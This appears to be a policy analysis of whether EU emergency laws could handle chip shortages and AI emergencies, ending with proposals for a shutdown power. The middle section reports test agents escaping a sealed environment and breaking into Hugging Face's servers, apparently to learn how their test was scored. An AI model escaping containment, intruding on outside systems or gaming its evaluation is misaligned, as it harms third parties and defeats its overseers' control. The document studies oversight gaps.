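While the Chips Act was still a draft, the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung concluded that crisis tools such as priority-rated orders and common purchasing were unfit to secure supplies in a crisis, given how the chip industry works. The Nexperia case seems to support that view. The Act was law by then, but its emergency powers played no part in ending the shortage.

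The case for restraint is that the powers in the Chips Act did not fit the cause of the shortage. Nexperia's factories were intact and the chips existed, but a Chinese ministry would not let the chips leave China, and no power in the Act applies to that ministry. A priority-rated order would also have addressed the wrong production step, because Europe had the wafers but lacked the packaging. Even a factory that could make a substitute would have needed weeks or months, and carmakers would still have had to approve the new part.

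Activation could also have done harm. The Commission had kept its monitoring results from industry to avoid panic buying, and a Council vote declaring a semiconductor crisis would have been a much more public warning. Activation might also have hardened China's position during the talks.

The timing also gives some support to restraint. If the Commission had begun the procedure on 16 October, when ACEA issued its first warning, the Council would have activated the crisis stage on 20 October under the fastest assumptions in the previous section. Companies' answers would then have arrived between about 27 October and 3 November. Under the slow assumptions, the Council would have voted on 13 December, five weeks after China eased the ban.

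The argument for restraint is convincing for priority-rated orders and common purchasing, since neither would have brought the chips back sooner. But restraint was hardly a choice, because the Commission could not have issued a priority-rated order in October 2025. The case therefore doesn't show how willing the Commission would be to use that power once it works.

The law did fail on compulsory questions. They were its most useful power in an unclear situation, but the European Commission could ask them only after a vote that requires the situation to be clear. The questions were ready, and asking them quietly would not have provoked China much. Answers by the end of October 2025 would have shown whether hospitals and power companies were at risk, and Europe would have needed that information badly if China had kept its ban in place until the spring. The Commission's proposal to allow such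 questions before a crisis had not become law by late October 2026.

Diplomacy may not work as well next time. It succeeded partly because one government could end the shortage by reversing its decision, and the United States wanted the same result. The Commission's example of a severe crisis is an earthquake that destroys advanced chip factories in Taiwan. In that case, it expects countries with remaining capacity to keep their output for themselves. European negotiators would be asking for a share of too few chips, and officials would have to decide which European users should get any they obtained. Priority-rated orders exist for such decisions, although none of the four factories with special status would replace Taiwan's most advanced chips.

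The dispute has also outlasted the export ban. Nexperia and its Chinese operations were still separate more than a year later, though interim chief executive Stefan Tilger thought they could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Li reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses Nexperia's court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

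By mid-November 2026 those managers were preparing to ask investors about buying a stake in Nexperia, and a Dutch court had ordered Wingtech not to interfere, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). If China restricts exports again in response, the Commission will have a task force and some practice, but it will still rely on companies to tell it voluntarily which critical sectors are running short.

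## Would any of these powers fit an AI emergency?

The AI Act fits one kind of AI emergency fairly well, where a company with European customers is selling a model that turns out to be dangerous. It fits much less well if the model is still in a laboratory, if attackers can switch between models, or if thousands of people already have their own copies. The Act does not help if Europe loses a model it depends on. IMERA and the Chips Act could soften the effects of some of these emergencies, but neither contains a power to stop a model.

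### A model on sale turns out to be dangerous

Suppose researchers find that the model behind a popular American chatbot can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards fail in one in five attempts. There is no sign yet that anyone has misused it.

The AI Act clearly covers this danger. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must address risks including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission decides alone, and under Article 93 it could ask the provider to offer the model only to vetted customers, or to withdraw it.

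The timing of the request would depend mostly on the evidence. The Commission could act within days if it trusted the researchers and treated the matter as urgent, but it could need more than three months if it insisted on questions, its own evaluation and a full hearing. The slower route seems more likely here, because a forecast of harm is much easier to dispute than a visible attack.

The AI Office would probably want to repeat the researchers' test, but it has little practice. In the months before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission can now demand access, but it might not use the full procedure until its first emergency. The scientific panel is also new, and first met in person on 23 November, according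 to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Even if the provider complied, the withdrawal would apply only in the EU, and a pathogen made elsewhere could still reach Europe. The withdrawal would help most if the provider responded by fixing the model for everyone. That seems fairly likely, since offering a safer version in Europe and a more dangerous one elsewhere would be hard to defend in public.

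IMERA and the Chips Act have no role here because nothing is in short supply.

### Agents under test break into outside systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

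Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told The Next Web that "we got lucky this time". The attackers were looking for information about their own test, and Hugging Face's business survived. Agents with the same abilities but a different goal could have done far more damage.

It is unclear how quickly EU officials learned of the break-in. Brando Benifei's complaint about the company blog post suggests that they heard late, but JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials about their incidents. Both accounts could be true, because a company can notify the AI Office without telling members of Parliament, or notify it only after publishing its own account.

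#### Does the AI Act apply?

The break-in caused no shortage and closed no border, so neither IMERA nor the Chips Act would have applied. Whether the AI Act applies depends largely on its exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market, and may differ for OpenAI's two models.

If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU when the incident happened, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a further test of Sol took place before its release. That argument is much stronger for the unreleased model.

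Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. In Pistillo's view, the most persuasive argument for coverage is that a company has to connect a model to tools, data and permissions to make it useful, which turns the model into part of an AI system. Under the Act's preamble, when a provider puts its own system into service, the model inside counts as placed on the market. A laboratory could therefore have "placed on the market" a model that it never sold to anyone.

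Agents fit this description well, since an agent is a model with tools and permission to use them. But the argument is stronger for agents that do a laboratory's daily work than for agents still being tested, which the company can say it has not yet put into service.

The argument also needs a link to the EU. Pistillo suggests that an internal AI system might have one if staff in Europe use the system or its output. A company could avoid both links by keeping its newest systems away from its European offices. A hacked server in Europe would be a weaker link, because it is a stretch to say that the victim of a break-in has "used" an AI system's output.

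The Commission may instead rely on its view that the duty to assess risks covers a model's whole life. Stanciuc reported, citing Bloomberg interviews with people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could then count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would not have to settle whether the escaped agents were on the market.

#### What the Commission could have ordered

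In July, the most useful order would have been to stop the tests or disconnect the agents. Even with its present powers, the Commission would have struggled to give that order. The evaluation it needs before asking for mitigation would have taken too long, and withdrawing Sol from the EU market would have cut off European customers while the tests continued in the United States. OpenAI's staff and Hugging Face's security team were the people who could stop the attack quickly.

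The Commission's response will mainly affect future tests. Virkkunen said in October, as Constantin reported, that the Commission's first questions to providers included whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape. Good answers, or a large fine for bad ones, might make another escape less likely. But 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies.

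### A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said some attackers used cheap open models and others used illicitly resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

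The British agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but used no new techniques, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The remedy is therefore mostly routine security work in thousands of organisations.

#### Why IMERA names cyberattacks but cannot stop one

Recital 7 of IMERA's preamble lists large-scale cyberattacks alongside forest fires and earthquakes, but the law contains no tools for fighting them. In a forest fire, for example, IMERA helps get pumps and fire crews across borders but does not give anyone the power to put out the fire.

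All of IMERA's measures deal with free movement or supply chains, because the EU based the law on its powers over the single market. A power to switch off an AI model would have little to do with either.

The autumn attacks would probably not have justified activating emergency mode, since the reports describe a rising number of attacks but no severe disruption to trade between EU countries. A worse attack could justify it. In June 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and disrupted container terminals in several countries, including in Rotterdam. The company's chairman later said staff had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

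Suppose attackers did this to five shipping companies at once, and some governments reserved the few firms that can repair hacked networks for domestic clients. If the Council listed those firms' services as crisis-relevant, the governments would have to let them work in other member states. Governments could also jointly buy replacement computers, and repair crews could keep crossing borders. At its fastest, the Council could act within a week, in time to help with a ten-day repair, but if it took a month to vote, most of the work would be over.

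#### What the AI Act would add

If investigators traced the attacks to one company's model, the Commission could ask the provider to restrict access or, after completing an evaluation, to tighten its safeguards. The provider could probably act sooner by closing the attackers' accounts on its own. The Act's incident reports might show that the same model had been used in attacks in several countries, if the victims and investigators told the provider.

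A full withdrawal would be a poor response to attacks like those of autumn 2026. Attackers could move to an open model within hours, while hospitals and power companies would lose a tool their security staff may use to find and fix weaknesses. Better access for defenders might do more good. The Commission put forward a plan for AI and cybersecurity in July (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). According to The Next Web, the Commission has also promised a blueprint for "structured access" to frontier models.

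The Chips Act would matter only if an attack shut down chip factories and caused a shortage.

### Europe loses a foreign model or its supply of AI chips

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

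#### Losing a model

The June withdrawal would probably not have met IMERA's conditions, because customers could still buy models from OpenAI, Google and others, or run an open one. The 19-day gap inconvenienced companies that had built products on Anthropic's best models, but it would not have stopped essential services across Europe unless many of those services had no alternative.

Losing every leading American model at once would be much more serious. The Next Web reports that Europe has no industry-leading alternative, although the French company Mistral is competing. If hospitals, banks and government offices stopped working properly and governments began reserving computing capacity for their own citizens, the Council could have grounds to act.

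It could then list AI and cloud services as crisis-relevant. Governments would have to stop blocking the supply of those services to other member states, and the Commission could buy replacement services on their behalf, such as computing time for running an open model. Priority-rated requests would not help, since they cover only goods. Nor could the Commission make an American provider restore access if American law prohibited it.

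Joint purchasing would take time as well. The Commission would have to find suppliers and sign contracts, and each hospital would then have to adapt its software and check that the new model worked safely. Even the first users would probably need more than a few weeks, and many would need months. An organisation that had already tested a second model could switch much sooner.

IMERA may therefore be more useful before such a loss than after it. The Commission could take two steps without a Council vote. It could base one of its stress tests on the sudden loss of American models, and it could encourage cloud companies and their largest customers to agree on a voluntary crisis protocol for deciding who gets scarce computing capacity first.

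The AI Act's emergency powers let authorities take models away from users but not keep a service running, so they would not fit an emergency caused by the loss of an AI service.

#### Losing AI chips

A cut in the supply of AI chips would hurt more slowly, because chips already in European data centres would keep working. Companies would first struggle to expand, and later to replace failed processors. It is doubtful that such a cut would be an AI emergency unless it came on top of another problem, such as losing access to American cloud services.

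The same delay makes it harder to show that the shortage is harming a critical sector, as the Chips Act's crisis stage requires. Digital infrastructure is a critical sector, so a data centre's inability to replace failed processors might count as harm, but a company's wish to build a larger data centre probably would not.

Even if the Council activated the crisis stage, priority-rated orders would yield few AI chips, because a factory can prioritise only products it makes. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's proposal for the Chips Act 2.0. Smaller nanometre labels denote newer, more advanced manufacturing processes.

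The proposal lists Europe's strengths as power electronics, microcontrollers, sensors, photonics, and manufacturing equipment and materials. Once priority-rated orders are ready for use, they might therefore secure parts for a data centre's power supply or cooling, but its AI processors would still have to come from abroad. Common purchasing could help if foreign factories had chips to sell, but it would achieve little if their governments banned exports.

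The Commission wants a European plant that combines leading-edge production with advanced packaging, and thinks pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. Meanwhile, its plans for new data centres are meant to increase European demand for AI chips, so the dependence may grow before it shrinks. Until such a plant exists, negotiation is probably the best response, as it was in the Nexperia dispute. Europe's position in chipmaking equipment would at least give its negotiators some leverage.

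### A dangerous open-weight model is already on people's computers

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web. Suppose a model this capable is released and, three weeks later, after thousands of people have downloaded it, testers find that it can plan and carry out attacks on water companies.

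The AI Act's trigger is probably met, because the provider has offered a dangerous model in the EU. The Commission could ask the provider to stop distributing the weights. Nobody could recall existing copies, but the request would still be worth making because it might reduce the number of new users.

The size of such a model makes it easier to contain, even though it can be downloaded. Even at half a byte per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in its working memory. Most people who want to use the full model would have to rent powerful servers or use a company that runs it for them. Authorities could ask those companies to stop offering it, which would slow casual misuse. However, a criminal group could buy its own hardware or rent it outside Europe, and developers often make smaller versions that need much less memory.

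However, it is unclear what would oblige these companies to comply. Article 93 concerns the model's provider, and a cloud company that only rents out servers is probably not one. Authorities could also turn to products built on the model, but few of the Act's safety rules apply to those yet.

The Digital Services Act might apply to websites that host the files, because it requires hosting services to deal with notices about illegal content. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that a research report in July 2026 alleged that Hugging Face gave people access to tools for generating sexual abuse images, and that the Commission said it was examining the findings. The Commission pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The images in that case are themselves illegal, but a general model that could help attack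 a water company may be dangerous without its files being illegal to host. A website could therefore have a stronger legal case for refusing to remove them.

IMERA could help only if attacks with the model disrupted trade or supplies, and the Chips Act only if they caused a chip shortage. The water companies would gain more from a quick warning and help fixing the weaknesses the model exploits.

### How the three laws compare

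| Emergency | IMERA (Council activates, Commission acts) | Chips Act crisis stage (Council activates, Commission acts) | AI Act (Commission or national authorities act) | Would help arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model on sale | Trigger not met | Trigger not met | Trigger met; Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall from the provider | Within days if the evidence is strong; otherwise up to three months or more |
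| Agents escape from a test | Trigger not met unless trade or supplies suffer severely | Trigger not met | Disputed; questions and fines for the laboratory, but no quick way to stop the test | Too late for the incident, perhaps in time to prevent another |
| Wave of cyberattacks | Trigger met only if movement or supply suffers severely; helps repair crews and buyers of equipment | Trigger met only if chips run short | Reaches the provider of a known model, but not the attackers | Providers and security teams would act first; IMERA might help with repairs |
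| Loss of a foreign model | Trigger met only if the loss is wide and hard to replace; joint purchasing of services | Trigger not met | No power to restore access | Weeks at best, probably months |
| Loss of AI chips | Excludes chips | Trigger possible; almost no European factory could fill an order | No power to obtain chips | No |
| Dangerous weights already downloaded | Covers severe effects on trade or supply only | Trigger not met unless chips run short | Reaches the provider and some products, but not the copies | Only before release |

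The AI Act can be used fastest, but it works only through companies that can still control their model and want to stay in the European market. IMERA is mainly useful for recovery. The Chips Act comes last because Europe would have almost nothing to redistribute in the one case where the act is relevant.

### Other EU crisis arrangements

The Digital Services Act has its own crisis mechanism in Article 36. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it, a board of national regulators can recommend that the Commission act. The Commission can then, without a Council vote, require very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to limit any contribution. The measures can last up to three months and can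 be extended by up to three more.

This could be useful if AI-generated false evacuation orders were spreading on social media during an attack. It would not stop the model that produced them, unless that model was part of a platform or search engine of this size. The platform also chooses its own measures, so the Commission cannot simply order it to turn off a feature.

EU countries have two networks for responding to cyberattacks. One links the national teams that handle technical incidents, and the other, EU-CyCLONe, links the officials who manage large cyber crises. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, governments can also ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies contracted to respond to serious incidents. These arrangements suit the third case better than any of the three standby laws because they bring technical help to the victims. But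 the reserve has limited capacity, so if a wave of attacks hit many countries at once, officials would have to choose whom to help first.

The Council also has its Integrated Political Crisis Response, which brings national representatives, EU institutions and experts together when a crisis affects several sectors. The country chairing the Council can activate it without a vote on a legal act. Governments used it during COVID-19 to exchange information and coordinate some of their actions, according to IMERA's preamble. It gives no one new powers over companies. In an AI emergency, it would probably be where cybersecurity officials, health ministers' advisers and the AI Office first heard the same briefing, which could speed up a later vote under IMERA.

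### Should the EU have a dedicated power over AI emergencies?

The Commission's public position is that Europe's existing AI rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, as Virkkunen said on 9 October, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). As a voluntary measure alongside the law, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September that she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how to support the industry's efforts "to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

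The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". On 16 November the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group warned that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, recommends full enforcement of the AI Act, independent testing and stronger safeguards for uses of AI that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. These measures would make emergencies less likely, but most would not give officials a faster way to stop one.

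American legislators have proposed something closer to an emergency tool. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Next Web reported that the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off models that cost at least $100 million to train.

#### What an EU power could contain

An EU version could start with the same duty. A shutdown order is useful only if the company can carry it out, and a laboratory running hundreds of agents at once may be unable to do so without preparation. The duty would have to cover models in testing as well as those on sale, and companies would have to rehearse shutdowns.

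The legislators could also add a power to order a temporary stop to the AI Act, which would settle the doubts about the legal basis of the Commission's interim orders. The stop could last, say, 14 days, with a hearing in the first week and quick review by a judge.

Two harder extensions would deal with the other gaps. One would apply the power to tests and internal use when their effects reach Europe. The other would let authorities tell hosting and cloud companies to stop distributing or running a particular set of weights. Neither would help if a foreign government switched off a model. Europe would need substitutes and spare computing capacity for that.

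The Commission could issue the order on its own or only after a Council vote. A vote would give the order more legitimacy but could take from two days to several weeks. As a compromise, the Commission could issue the order immediately, and the order would lapse unless the Council confirmed it within 14 days.

#### The case against one

Overreach is a serious risk, and events in the United States in June give some reason to worry. The US government had said it did not intend to license AI models. Yet after it used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit a release, Lawfare's analysis concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. A European emergency power could grow in the same way if officials hinted at using it whenever they disliked a launch. Fixed time limits and published reasons would reduce this risk, but a company that fears an order may give in before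 one is issued, leaving courts nothing to review.

The EU also has no one in California to enforce an order about tests there. The company might obey to protect its European business, but the US government could tell it not to, or retaliate against the EU. Cooperation between the EU and the US would work better, if relations were good enough to attempt it.

Officials would also have to act on weak evidence. The basic facts about the Hugging Face incident took weeks to settle. The Next Web reported in the first days that the models had broken in to steal the answers to a test. METR's investigation in August concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Both would be serious failures, but they require different fixes, and an order written in the first week might have demanded the wrong one. This uncertainty is a good argument for short orders that only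 pause an activity, but a weaker argument against having the power at all, since officials will face the same problem under Article 93.

Withdrawing a model could also harm the people who depend on it. If a hospital uses it to sort emergency calls, an order that removes it overnight could injure patients, perhaps before the danger the order was meant to prevent had hurt anyone. The EU could itself cause the kind of sudden loss of service it fears from a foreign government. The power would therefore need to include intermediate measures, such as blocking new customers, disabling one capability or exempting hospitals and security teams. The Commission would have to know in advance who depends on which model, and it has no complete list.

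These objections apply most strongly to a broad power to halt AI development or command companies worldwide, and much less to a duty to maintain and rehearse a shutdown. That duty takes nothing away from users until someone has good reason to carry out the shutdown. A short stop order for models on sale is also defensible, because the Commission already has most of that power in a less certain form. Extending the order to laboratory tests would be harder to justify legally and to enforce, even though the best-documented emergency of 2026 began in a laboratory test.

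A new power could also easily take two years to pass through ordinary lawmaking, and laboratories would release several more generations of models in that time. More staff, tested access to the leading models and a phone number that laboratories answer at night would help sooner, and the EU could arrange all three without changing the law.
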